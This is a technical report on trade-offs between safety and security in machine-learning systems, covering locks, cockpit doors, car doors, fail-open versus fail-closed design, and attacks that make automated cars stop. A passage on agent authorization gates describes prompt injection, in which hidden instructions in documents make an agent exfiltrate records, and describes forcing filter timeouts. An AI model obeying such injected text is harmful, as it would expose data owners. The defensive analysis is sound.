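# Conflicting safety and security requirements in machine learning systems and how they are resolved

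## Safety, security and what counts as a conflict

A machine learning system gets part of its behavior from patterns in data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Such systems now steer cars and read medical scans, and their builders have to meet both safety and security requirements. Safety requirements protect people from harm by the system, while security requirements protect the system and the information in it from unauthorized people. The two are usually compatible, but sometimes a design can satisfy one only by giving up some of the other. For example, the doors of a driverless taxi should open for anyone who tries the handle when the cabin is on fire, but only for the customer when the car is waiting at the curb. Engineers dealt with such conflicts in pipelines and chemical plants before they encountered them in machine learning, and much of the vocabulary comes from that earlier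 work.

### The two requirements

Under a safety requirement, a system must not harm people, whatever causes it to fail. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) traces the usual engineering definition of safety to the standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

A security requirement is a demand that a system keep unauthorized parties from controlling it, disabling it or learning protected information from it. ISO/IEC 27000 splits information security into three properties: confidentiality (only authorized people can read the information), integrity (nobody can alter it without authority) and availability (authorized users can get at it when they need it). Privacy of personal data also belongs under security. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards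 agency NIST (2025) groups leaks of training data and leaks of the model's own workings under "privacy", and notes that the term in traditional cybersecurity would be "confidentiality".

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) instead distinguishes the two by intent, with safety covering accidents and security covering deliberate attacks. Zhao favors Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's definition, in which safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment and security concerns the harm the environment does to the system. Usage is even looser outside engineering. Chinese has long used one word, *anquan*, for both, and in February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A definition based on outcome is the most useful for studying conflicts, because a car crash harms the passengers just as much whether a hijacker drove the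 car into a wall or its brakes wore out. Lin and colleagues themselves class the hijacker's crash as a safety failure caused by a security breach.

Message transmission illustrates the difference between safety and security. A sender worried about noise on the line attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver recomputes it. This catches accidental errors but not deliberate tampering, because an adversary can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect tampering, the sender needs a message authentication code, which nobody can compute without a secret key. The drawback is that a system that relies on keys can't distinguish an honest person without the key from an attacker.

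### What a learned component changes

An inspector can read the rule that a conventional brake controller uses to decide when to brake. A learned pedestrian detector depends instead on weights, the numbers that training adjusted until the detector's answers fit the labeled examples. These don't give engineers a rule to read, so they find out how the detector behaves mostly by testing it. Learning from data also allows a new kind of attack called poisoning, in which someone who controls part of the training data changes what the model learns. NIST points out that much of modern cryptography rests on formal proofs, but that the widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, so the case for most of their protections is that they have worked so far.

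A learned component can also be wrong when nothing has broken. Zhao gives the example of a vehicle perception system that has no hardware fault but misses a pedestrian because its performance is limited in some conditions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such risks. The same system may also be open to remote attack or poisoned data, and from the outside a missed pedestrian looks the same whether the model is weak or has been tampered with.

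The last change concerns outputs. Every answer a model gives carries some information about the model and about the data behind it, and an attacker may need nothing more than the ability to send queries and read the replies. Three attacks recur in this literature:

- **Model extraction** builds a copy of a model from its answers to queries. The attacker sends inputs, records the outputs and trains a substitute on the pairs.
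- **Membership inference** decides whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model on patients with one disease, a "yes" reveals a diagnosis.
- **Model inversion** reconstructs private data from a model's outputs or explanations, for instance an approximate face from a face recognition system.

### Four relations

Safety and security requirements do not always conflict, and the standard scheme distinguishes four possible relations between them. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (industrial control systems), by Li and Hankin (2015), credits this scheme to Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès and Marc Bouissou, who published it in 2010.

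*Conditional dependency* holds when one property requires the other. Zhao's example is a driverless car whose makers argue that they have a countermeasure for every hazard they identified. If an attacker gets past the signature check on software updates and installs a version with altered perception thresholds, that safety argument fails, even though the makers may have missed no hazard.

In *mutual reinforcement*, a measure taken for either safety or security also helps the other. *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of fire protection in a data center, which protects the building and prevents data loss. Another of its examples, explosion-proofing in a plant, illustrates *independence* because it does not directly affect who may read the plant's production data.

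*Antagonism* is the relation between safety and security that produces conflicts. In the textbook example, a locked door traps people in a fire, but an unlocked one lets in a burglar. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) used this example in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* to compare fourteen methods for modeling safety and security together. They found that none had introduced a new construct for the interaction between the two, and concluded that its exact nature is "still ill-understood". They proposed a stricter definition, in which two unwanted events are antagonistic with respect to a third event if one follows when the third happens and the other follows when it does not. For example, "locked in during a fire" and "attacker walks through the door" are antagonistic with respect to "door unlocked".

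### An exact definition, and the unlock example

Even the stricter definition leaves out the circumstances in which requirements conflict. Keeping a door locked conflicts with fire safety only when there is a fire and someone without a key needs to get out. The rest of this report therefore defines a conflict as a *reachable situation* in which meeting a safety requirement means breaching or weakening a security requirement, or the reverse.

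Requirements engineering has a formal version for the "breaching" half. Luo, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?*, take it from Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues, who called the phenomenon divergence. Start with a set of goals and a set of facts about the world. The goals diverge if there is a boundary condition B such that:

1. the facts, all the goals and B together are contradictory;
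2. dropping any single goal removes the contradiction;
3. B is not simply the statement that the goals fail.

One example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and stop when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. An engineer can satisfy both goals for years, but they conflict when high water and methane occur together, which is called the boundary condition. *ACoRe* (2023), a paper on automatically repairing specifications with such conflicts, uses the same example and boundary condition.

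Both of the mine's goals are safety goals, but a car door gives a case with one of each:

- Safety goal: whenever there is an emergency, the door unlocks.
- Security goal: whenever the person at the door is unauthenticated, the door stays locked.

Both goals hold when the door unlocks for the owner in an emergency, and when it stays locked as a stranger tries the handle of a parked car. Let B be "an emergency, with an unauthenticated person at the door". The safety goal then requires an unlocked door and the security goal a locked one, so the first test is met. The second is also met, because the controller has a permissible action if either goal is dropped. The third test separates conflicts from breakdowns. If the lock jams while the owner is trying to escape, the safety goal fails even though both goals allowed the door to unlock.

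The second test also excludes situations that cannot occur. Suppose every person who could ever stand at that door carried a working key. Then B would contradict the facts by itself, dropping a goal would not remove the contradiction, and there would be no conflict to resolve. Under Luo and colleagues' definition, a designer resolves a divergence by changing the goals or the facts. Giving firefighters a credential changes the facts and makes the bad situation rarer, but it can still occur because the person at the door may be a passer-by.

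Earlier definitions get this example wrong. Gu and colleagues (2015) looked for pairs of requirements with the same condition and subject but opposite actions. Their search would miss the two door goals, which have different conditions (an emergency, an unauthenticated person). In *Contradictions Identification of Safety and Security Requirements for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sun, Ding and colleagues (2023) identify contradictory actions that arise from different conditions as the kind that earlier work tends to miss. Li and Hankin's definition is too broad. They call any state that is safe but insecure, or secure but unsafe, a "conflicting state". This includes a laboratory whose staff forgot to lock up, even though no safety requirement prevented them from locking it.

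### Contradiction, competition and shared output

The door is a case of **logical contradiction**, meaning that in some reachable situation no action satisfies both requirements. For learned systems, the "situation" has to include what the system can observe. A car that receives radio messages from other cars should act on every genuine warning of emergency braking and ignore every forged one. These goals never conflict for any actual message, since no message is both genuine and forged. But a filter can examine only the message, and some genuine warnings look suspicious. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) notes that security systems that filter aggressively can drop a real braking alert while blocking a fake one, and calls this trade-off the most consistently overlooked design constraint in its field. It proposes leaving doubtful messages to a roadside unit that has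 context from several vehicles. This extra information reduces the conflict because fewer genuine messages are indistinguishable from forged ones.

In **competition for a shared resource**, safety and security requirements conflict only when together they need more than is available. In their 2024 survey, Sun and colleagues note that authentication delays access to safety-critical functions. Suppose a vehicle must act on a stop command within 100 milliseconds and its perception model uses 70 of them. A signature check that takes 10 milliseconds fits. If the check takes 40 milliseconds when the network is busy, the designer must either drop it or miss the deadline at those times. A faster processor would resolve this conflict, but not the one over the door.

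This is where the word "weakening" in the definition is needed, because well before the deadline passes each requirement may already be eating into the other's margin. Kolb and colleagues show how to write such a relation in probabilities. Let A stand for "the command goes through authentication". The two requirements are antagonistic if

P(late stop | A) > P(late stop | not A), and
P(forged command accepted | not A) > P(forged command accepted | A).

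Safety and security conflict if the same choice makes a safety failure more likely and a security failure less likely, or the reverse. Li and Hankin measure such conflicts more crudely and call them conflicting effects. They score a state's safety by counting the desired safety conditions it satisfies, from a fixed list, and subtracting the undesired ones it satisfies. They score security the same way, then look for countermeasures that raise one score while lowering the other.

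The remaining kind, **one output with two readers**, is the most closely tied to machine learning. A model that classifies skin lesions might report "benign, 55 percent" for one image and "benign, 99 percent" for another. The physician needs the percentage to know when to order a biopsy. An attacker who is copying the model can use it too, because it contains more information about the model than the label alone. Lin and colleagues describe a general tension in which transparency that helps people debug a system and judge how far to trust it may also expose its weak points. Authentication helps less here than it does with a door, because the attacker may be a paying customer who is entitled to query the model. The conflict arises only if somebody hostile can send queries. If the model runs on a closed hospital network and the staff are trustworthy, it can give the physician the percentage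 at full precision.

### Where conflicts arise in a system's life

*Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* (Menon and Vidalis, 2021) sorts common areas of conflict by the development phase in which they appear. The taxonomy covers safety-critical systems in general, and four of its rows matter most for learned components.

| Phase | Safety practice | Security practice |
|---|---|---|
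| Requirements | Existing standards do not recommend AI for the most critical systems | Sophisticated monitoring for attacks relies on AI |
| Design | Analysts need the longest time a computation can take | Random delays hide timing patterns that can betray a secret key |
| Maintenance | Engineers must revalidate the system after a patch | Engineers must install patches as new threats emerge |
| Risk assessment | Software is assumed to fail the same way each time, so past failures are a guide | The chance of an attack shifts with what attackers know and want |

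Menon and Vidalis warn that an entry in the table does not mean that any particular system has a conflict there. By the definition above, some entries are not conflicts between requirements at all. The risk assessment row describes two professions with different methods of estimation, which can lead to bad decisions without any situation in which the requirements collide. The design row is competition for time: a random delay with a known maximum is compatible with worst-case analysis as long as the maximum fits the schedule. (For many of the rest the two recommend defense in depth, meaning overlapping layers of protection.)

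Machine learning intensifies the maintenance conflict in the table more than the others. After a conventional patch, an engineer can often trace which functions the new code affects and concentrate the tests there. Retraining adjusts weights that the model uses for many inputs at once, so a change meant to stop one attack can alter answers in unrelated cases, and testing only part of the system is no longer justified. There is also more pressure to update. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* recommends refining attack detectors continuously across a whole fleet, so that an attack on one car improves the defenses of all. If such a detector can suppress a braking alert, every refinement changes a safety-critical system, and the safety practice in the table would require revalidation each time.

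The conflict in the requirements row arises only with machine learning. It matters more when the learned monitor has authority to cut a connection, because its errors can then endanger people directly. If the monitor only raises an alarm for a human analyst, they don't. Machine learning also worsens the conflict in the risk assessment row, because a learned component's failures depend on the inputs it meets. A clean record on last year's roads is therefore weaker evidence of safety on this year's, and an attacker can search for inputs that make the component fail. The conflict in the design row follows the same logic as before, though a large model leaves less time for the delay.

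### A conflict or a poor design?

On October 4, 2021, all of Facebook's services went down for about six hours. Arnaboldi and Aspinall (2022), in *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties*, reconstructed the events from the company's own account and an outside one. An engineer sent a faulty update to the company's backbone routers, and the program that should have caught the error missed it. The company's name servers, which tell the rest of the internet where to find its machines, then withdrew themselves from view, as an internal safety procedure prescribed. What prolonged the outage was a security response that shut off remote access, so that engineers had to go to the servers in person. Arnaboldi and Aspinall treat the remote repair and the security response as antagonistic: one restores service, the other blocks the restoration. (They use "safety" broadly, for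 accidental failure; a social network's outage is a mild harm next to a crash.)

This case resembles the locked door, but it fails the test for a conflict because one action could in principle have satisfied both requirements. The security requirement was to keep unauthorized parties out, and the engineers were authorized. A separate maintenance channel with its own authentication would have let them in and kept attackers out, but the designers had not provided one. The repair therefore conflicted with a particular security measure, which blocked more people than the requirement called for. If the company had reason to think that attackers held its engineers' credentials, the conflict would have been real, because no remote check could have told the two groups apart.

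A harder case can combine poor design with a real conflict. Sun and colleagues mention a European luxury car that unlocks its doors if it rolls over in an accident, which also makes it easier to break into. If a thief could trigger this in an empty parked car, that part would be poor design, because nobody inside needs rescuing and a seat sensor could keep the doors locked. After a real rollover with people inside, the sensor doesn't help. The doors have to open for a rescuer whom the car cannot identify, so a thief could open them too.

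## Fail-safe and fail-secure behavior

Some conflicts between safety and security appear only when a system breaks down. An electric lock that normally opens only for people with valid badges can't check badges without power, so its designer has to decide in advance whether a power failure will leave it unlocked or locked for everyone. Engineers call the first choice fail-safe and the second fail-secure, and software developers later borrowed these terms.

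### Three terms from door locks

When the power goes out, a **fail-safe** lock unlocks and a **fail-secure** lock stays locked. *Fail safe vs fail secure*, a guide by the security equipment maker Axis Communications, gives the magnetic lock as the most common fail-safe type. Its electromagnet holds the door closed until the current stops. A fail-secure lock needs current to unlock. More generally, a fail-safe system fails into the state that protects people, and a fail-secure system fails into the state that keeps unauthorized parties out. A **fail-operational** system keeps performing its essential function after a failure, perhaps at a reduced level. For example, a lock with a backup battery is fail-operational if it keeps reading badges during a power outage.

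A fail-secure lock need not trap anyone, because people inside can still retract the latch by pushing the panic bar, and the lock controls only entry from outside (iDigHardware, *QQ Fail Secure Electrified Hardware*, 2023). According to iDigHardware's *FAQs About Fail Safe and Fail Secure* (2022), this is why fail-secure hardware is much more common than fail-safe hardware on doors where it does not affect exit. The textbook conflict over the locked door in a fire therefore mostly does not arise for people trying to get out, but it remains for rescuers trying to get in.

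The hardware labels can also mislead, because a "fail-secure" setting sometimes protects people. According to iDigHardware's *Fail Safe vs Fail Secure When and Where* (2012), an electric strike (the powered catch in a door frame) must be fail-secure on a fire door so that the door stays latched in a fire. The latched door holds back flames. If it has a panic bar on the inside, people can still get out, so the door is both fail-safe and fail-secure.

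Software developers more often say that a check *fails open* if it lets requests through when it breaks, and *fails closed* if it blocks them. Some security writers call the second behavior "fail-safe". Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 list of security design principles includes "fail-safe defaults", under which a system refuses access unless someone has explicitly granted it. Below, "fail-safe" refers only to protecting people. A check that fails closed is fail-secure, but whether it is also fail-safe depends on what it blocks.

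### The Germanwings cockpit door

On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit shortly after the plane reached cruising altitude. The co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing 150 people, as Rappler reported.

Regulators had required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and this one could withstand small-arms fire and grenade shrapnel. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, described in its final report how the electric lock responded to different events:

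| Event | Response of the lock |
|---|---|
| The lock loses power | The door unlocks |
| Someone outside enters the emergency code and no pilot reacts | A buzzer sounds in the cockpit for 15 seconds, then the door unlocks for 5 seconds |
| A pilot moves the switch to LOCK | The door stays locked and the keypad outside is disabled for 5 minutes, which the pilot can renew |

The first two responses are fail-safe, letting the cabin crew reach pilots who have passed out, for example. The third overrides the emergency code, which matters if a hijacker has learned the code or forced a flight attendant to enter it. During the descent, the cockpit recorder picked up one buzz from the keypad, four intercom calls and five bursts of noise like violent blows on the door. The lock had not failed, but its designers, who had planned for a pilot unable to respond, had not considered that a pilot might use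 it against the rest of the crew.

The cockpit door's two goals have the same form as the car door's. The safety goal is that whenever the pilot inside is unfit to fly, another crew member can get in. The security goal is that whenever the pilot inside refuses entry, nobody can get in. The goals conflict when an unfit pilot refuses entry.

A fingerprint reader could have confirmed that the captain was authorized, but hijackers can force a captain's finger onto a reader, and no reader can distinguish a captain acting freely from one acting under threat. This differs from the Facebook outage, where a better maintenance channel could have admitted the authorized engineers. BEA considered such a reader, a key that a pilot would take along when leaving, and moving the door behind the lavatory so that pilots would not have to leave the protected area. It concluded that each of these designs would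 either reduce security or add cost with little or no security benefit.

BEA's list of earlier incidents includes one from 2012, when a JetBlue captain became incoherent in flight, left the cockpit, and then tried to enter his code to get back in. The first officer called on the passengers to restrain him, and the plane landed safely. A fingerprint lock that nobody inside could override would have let him back in. The Germanwings door therefore presents a true conflict between safety and security, because any rule that lets a sane captain in against the will of a suicidal co-pilot would also admit a disturbed captain whom a sane co-pilot was trying to keep out.

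Moving the cockpit door so that a lavatory is behind it would leave a pilot alone in the cockpit less often, without changing who controls the door when that happens, but passengers would lose the lavatory. BEA recommended no changes to cockpit doors because it considered attacks from the cabin a greater threat than pilot suicide. Three days after the crash, the European aviation regulator had recommended keeping two authorized people in the cockpit at all times. BEA accepted that a flight attendant could then open the door, but noted that suicides had occurred with two pilots present and that the rule puts an additional person within reach of the controls.

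### Powered car doors

Many electric cars have doors that open with a button or touch panel, and outside handles that lie flush with the body. A severe crash can cut the car's 12-volt supply. The buttons then stop working and the outside handles may not extend (Huang, 2026, *Tesla, Eight Other Carmakers Issue China’s Largest NEV Recall*). A mechanical release inside is the usual backup, but it can be hard to find. The US road safety regulator's *ODI Resume* (NHTSA, 2026) describes the 2022 Tesla Model 3 as having an unlabeled lever on each front door and no mechanical release on the back doors.

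Bloomberg journalists found at least 15 deaths in a dozen incidents in which occupants or rescuers could not open the doors of a Tesla that had crashed and caught fire (*US to Begin Work on New Car Door Safety Rules*, Claims Journal, 2026). Not all 15 would necessarily have survived with working doors, but in several cases people survived the impact and died in the fire. In its own records, NHTSA found only one complaint about a concealed and unlabeled release among about 179,000 Model 3s from 2022, and it came from the person who had petitioned for an investigation.

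In July 2026 NHTSA denied that petition but granted another, which asked for a rule requiring a "robust and obvious door egress system" in all vehicles. The grant only commits the agency to gather information and comments before deciding whether to issue a standard. A lawyer for a road safety group notes in *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* (Kovac, 2026) that other vehicle safety rules have taken up to 15 years. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told Bloomberg that he did not expect carmakers to have to comply before 2030. A bill that would force NHTSA to require mechanical releases inside the car passed a House committee in May 2026, but neither chamber had passed it by late July.

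China has moved faster, with a mandatory standard that takes effect on January 1, 2027 and requires a mechanically released handle on the inside and outside of every door except the tailgate (Li, 2026, *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard*). All cars on sale must comply by 2029, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), which also reports that concealed handles remain legal if they have a mechanical release. Michigan Public (2026) likewise describes the rule as a ban on exclusively electronic handles, though news reports often call it a ban on hidden handles.

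The standard does not cover cars already on the road. In August 2026, nine carmakers announced recalls of about 4.3 million such cars in China, including 2.98 million Teslas (The Straits Times, *EV brands including Tesla recall record 4.3 million vehicles in China*, 2026). Huang puts the total at 4.2 million. The remedies include warning labels and, for most brands, a software update. Tesla's update lowers the windows automatically after a collision. The window motors are electric, so this helps only if the windows drop before the power fails.

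For people inside the car, safety hardly conflicts with security. Security doesn't require a car to keep its passengers in, and an obvious mechanical lever would do the job of a panic bar. Huang attributes the spread of flush handles to their looks, aerodynamics and high-tech appeal. The US standard for door latches adds a second safety requirement, which aims to keep doors latched during a crash so that people aren't thrown out, but this applies during the impact, and escape comes afterwards.

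Rescuers outside are harder to provide for, because a mechanical handle doesn't help them if the door is locked. The car therefore has to unlock when it crashes, which raises the same conflict as the luxury car that unlocks after a rollover. The conflict is small, because resolving it in favor of safety only leaves a car unlocked at a crash scene. Most of the deaths in Bloomberg's count therefore look like failures to provide a usable backup and are weak evidence of a conflict between safety and security.

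### When a learned component fails

A magnetic lock releases the door when it loses power, so it needs no separate detector for a power failure. Failures in learned components rarely trigger a response by themselves. A model usually still produces an output when given an unfamiliar input, so engineers have to add a trigger, such as a minimum confidence or a time limit, and decide what the system should do when it fires.

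Suppose that a car's **perception model** reports a pedestrian ahead with only 5 percent confidence. Failing open means treating the road as clear, which endangers the pedestrian if there is one. Failing closed means braking, which endangers the passengers and anyone following closely. Let *p* be the probability that the pedestrian is real, *H* the harm of driving on if so, and *B* the expected harm of braking hard. Braking is better when

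*p* > *B* / *H*.

If *H* is 100 times *B*, the car should brake whenever the model's confidence is above 1 percent. With a truck close behind, *B* might be a tenth of *H*, which raises the threshold to 10 percent. At 5 percent confidence, the car should therefore brake hard on an empty road but not in front of the truck. The calculation assumes that the model's confidence matches the true probability, an assumption that is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

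Switching the model off does not make a moving car safe. At 30 meters per second, a car that brakes at 5 meters per second squared takes six seconds and 90 meters to stop, and it needs working perception throughout. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing, and attackers may learn to trigger stops deliberately.

The second case is an **authorization gate** for a language model agent. The agent acts through other software, for instance by sending email or changing records, and the gate checks each action against a list of permissions before allowing it. The gate is needed partly because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. If the gate crashes and fails open, the agent can carry out those instructions unchecked and harm whoever owns the data or accounts. *Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025) proposes an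 architecture that treats all incoming data as hostile until it passes validation. Its input checks protect the system only if every request goes through them, so they must not fail open.

Failing closed stops the attacker, but it can also stop the agent halfway through a task. For example, an agent moving a hospital's patient alarms to a new server might turn off the old alarm service just before the gate crashes. The gate's default would then block the command to start the new service, leaving patients without alarms. Although not every task can be reordered, the designer can avoid most of the danger here by having the agent start the new service before it stops the old one, so that an interruption at any point leaves at least one running.

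When a content filter, often a second model that screens messages for dangerous material, times out, the effect of failing open or closed depends on how the failures are distributed. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and its filter times out at random on 1 message in 1,000. If the filter fails open, 1,000 messages a day go unscreened, and on average one harmful message gets through every ten days. If it fails closed, the service blocks about 1,000 harmless messages a day, some of which may be urgent, such as a parent asking what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach.

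These figures, which make failing open seem reasonable, assume that timeouts are accidents. Schwarz lists causing latency spikes with computationally heavy requests among attackers' goals. If a filter fails open, an attacker who can make it time out on chosen messages can get every harmful one through. Failing closed prevents this, but an attacker who overloads the filter can then block other users' requests. Schwarz proposes measuring both the share of legitimate requests that a defense blocks and the delay it adds. The two are linked here because a longer time limit means fewer timeouts but slower answers.

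### Degraded modes

In all three cases, the choice between failing open and failing closed is too coarse. Designers can instead sort a system's functions by risk in advance and keep only the low-risk ones when a check fails. This is a **degraded mode**, a limited form of fail-operational behavior. The car slows gently and pulls over using a second sensor. The agent can no longer start new tasks, but it can still alert a human and run pre-approved recovery steps. The chatbot shows fixed, human-written emergency advice that needs no filtering. Some robot designs similarly keep a separate set of emergency actions.

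The argument for a fallback mode that keeps only the essential function is strongest when shutting the system off would leave people in danger and a simple mechanism can provide that function. For example, a panic bar lets people out of a building without electricity, though it doesn't let anyone in. A chatbot that helps people choose films can fail closed, because shutting it off endangers no one and no simple mechanism could do its job.

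Degraded modes have drawbacks, however. The fallback has to be independent of whatever failed, which may require buying another sensor or computer. It also has to be tested in combination with other failures, and ten components that can each be working or broken have 1,024 combinations. People also have to be able to use it. Under the Model 3 owner's manual, as NHTSA describes it, drivers should use the mechanical lever only when the car has no power or when otherwise necessary. Many occupants will therefore first try to use it after a crash.

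An attacker can also try to cause the failure that activates degraded mode, because its checks are weaker. A partial defense is to allow only actions in degraded mode that the full checks would have approved. For the hospital agent, that means approving each recovery step in advance, while the gate still works. Designers also have to judge whether a function is "low-risk" for both safety and security. Letting an agent read records but not change them may be harmless for patient safety, but if the agent can still send messages, a hidden instruction can make it copy those records into a message to the attacker.

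## Safe stops that an attacker can trigger

An automated car in a degraded mode usually ends up stopping. A stationary car can't run anyone over, so designers program cars to stop when their estimates of their surroundings are too uncertain for them to keep driving. This also makes the cars easy to disable, because an attacker only has to increase that uncertainty enough. Safety requires the car to stop for anything that might be a hazard, while security requires that outsiders not be able to disable it. These requirements conflict whenever an outsider can produce sensor readings that the car can't distinguish from those of a real hazard.

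### The minimal risk condition

Engineers call the state the car tries to reach the **minimal risk condition**. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot complete its trip. The vehicle might be unable to continue because of a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, or departure from the system's operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions it is meant to handle).

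The definition does not specify where the car should stop. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) notes that a stop on a wide shoulder with the flashers on clearly qualifies, but a stop in an active travel lane is a difficult case. Draft guidance for a United Nations regulation on automated driving, which uses the term "mitigated risk condition", accepts either, with examples ranging from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). The regulation will count as adopted in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object (United Nations (2026)). In April 2026 the engineering society SAE pointed out that the draft would not require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

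The risk in a "minimal risk condition" can still be high. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, observe that the concept assumes surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) warns that stopping does not necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Moving the car again can also be dangerous. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a remote operator may have to choose between leaving a car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then drove on and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous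 Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

### Traffic cones and cardboard boxes

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel disabled driverless cars in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their hoods. The group did this dozens of times, and each car stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone (LAist). A reporter from Mission Local watched the protesters stop a Waymo and a Cruise car in the middle of a street within 45 minutes. The protesters needed only a borrowed cone and a few seconds for each stop, but the company had to send staff, who in the protesters' experience could arrive in as little as ten minutes.

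The group was protesting ahead of a state vote on expanding the robotaxi services. In its video, it complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and it told viewers to check that a car was empty before putting a cone on it (Fortune (2023)). Disabling the cars counts as an attack here because the protesters were not authorized to do it, but they did not intend to injure anyone.

An attacker can make a self-driving car stop without touching it. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied planners, the programs that decide whether a car should proceed, stop or change lanes. Their testing tool, PlanFuzz, adds harmless-looking objects to simulated traffic scenes and searches for cases in which an object changes the car's decision when, by ordinary driving norms, it shouldn't. It found nine vulnerabilities in three planners from two open-source driving systems,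 Apollo and Autoware. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

One planner added a safety margin to every object beside the road and then checked whether the remaining gap was wider than the car. Cardboard boxes entirely outside the lane could make a clear lane fail this check. In simulation, the car stopped in front of the boxes and was still there half an hour later. Wan and colleagues also drove a real car past two such objects by hand and ran the recorded sensor data through the planner, which produced a stop decision for every frame.

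The study is dated and covered only open-source planners with hand-written rules, but its analysis of the causes is still useful. One of the nine vulnerabilities was probably a programming error, and Wan and colleagues attribute the other eight to overcautious settings or logic. In five of those eight, the planner wrongly predicted what a vehicle, pedestrian or parked bicycle was about to do. These five are closer to poor design than to true conflicts between safety and security, because a planner that recognizes that a bicycle is parked does not need to wait for it to cross.

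The other three came from the size of the safety margins, where safety and security do conflict. A margin that protects a cyclist also lets a box block the lane, but Wan and colleagues warn that reducing it may compromise safety. They suggest adjusting the margin to the car's speed, since a slower car needs less room. The car could then drive slowly past the boxes instead of stopping permanently.

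### Waiting for a second look

Many automated cars detect obstacles with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used inexpensive passive objects near the road to make a nonexistent obstacle appear in the LiDAR data. A real test car driving at 8 km/h stopped for it. In simulation, a car braked from more than 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the car behind ran into it. The collision happened in all three arrangements they reported, but the following car used only a simple rule for keeping its distance.

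One defense is a persistence requirement, under which the car brakes only after it detects an obstacle in several consecutive frames. If noise causes a false detection with probability 0.01 in each frame and the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. The table assumes that the car travels at 20 meters per second and processes 10 frames per second, the rate of the LiDAR that Yahia and colleagues used.

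| Frames required | Average time between false alarms from noise | Added delay | Distance traveled during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | none | none |
| 2 | 17 minutes | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| 3 | 28 hours | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| 5 | 32 years | 0.4 s | 8 m |

Each additional frame required before a stop makes false alarms from noise about a hundred times rarer. But an attacker who controls every frame only has to keep the phantom in place for three frames instead of one, which delays the stop by a fifth of a second. Objects left at the roadside can easily sustain a phantom for that long.

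The delay also applies to real obstacles. A car traveling at 20 meters per second that brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop. If a pedestrian is 40 meters away, the car stops just in time without the persistence requirement. With a three-frame requirement, it has 36 meters left when it starts to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 23 km/h.

The benefit against noise also depends heavily on false detections being independent from one frame to the next. Steam from a manhole, for example, may look like an obstacle for several frames. If one false detection raises the chance of another in the next frame to one half, the chance of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 400.

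Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl tested a requirement that an obstacle persist for three frames before it triggers emergency braking (*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, 2025). They worked in simulation and inserted the errors an attack would cause directly into the list of detected objects, without reproducing the physical attacks. A phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8 percent of highway runs. The persistence requirement cut false emergency braking by 63.7 percent.

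This figure probably overstates the protection against a competent attacker. In 72.6 percent of the highway runs with false braking, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds, or about three frames at 10 frames per second. The requirement filters out such brief phantoms, but an attacker who knew about it would try to make them last longer.

Ganiuly and colleagues also tested the opposite error, in which the car ahead disappears from the detector's output. When it disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3 percent of highway runs ended in a collision. Adding a fallback that slowed the car whenever its detections became unstable cut collisions to 9.4 percent of runs and raised average travel time by 6.8 percent. An attacker could trigger this fallback by making detections flicker, but that would only slow the car. Slowing down is therefore a better response to doubtful evidence than an emergency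 stop, at least if the car still brakes hard for confirmed obstacles. The controllers in the study were deliberately simple, so the percentages are a poor guide to commercial cars.

Checking the LiDAR against another sensor can provide information that waiting can't. Yahia and colleagues used a thermal camera and found no temperature difference between the phantom and the ground around it. But they caution that a camera may miss a real obstacle in the dark, so a car that ignored everything its camera couldn't confirm would sometimes ignore a pedestrian. A second sensor therefore reduces the conflict only in conditions where that sensor works well.

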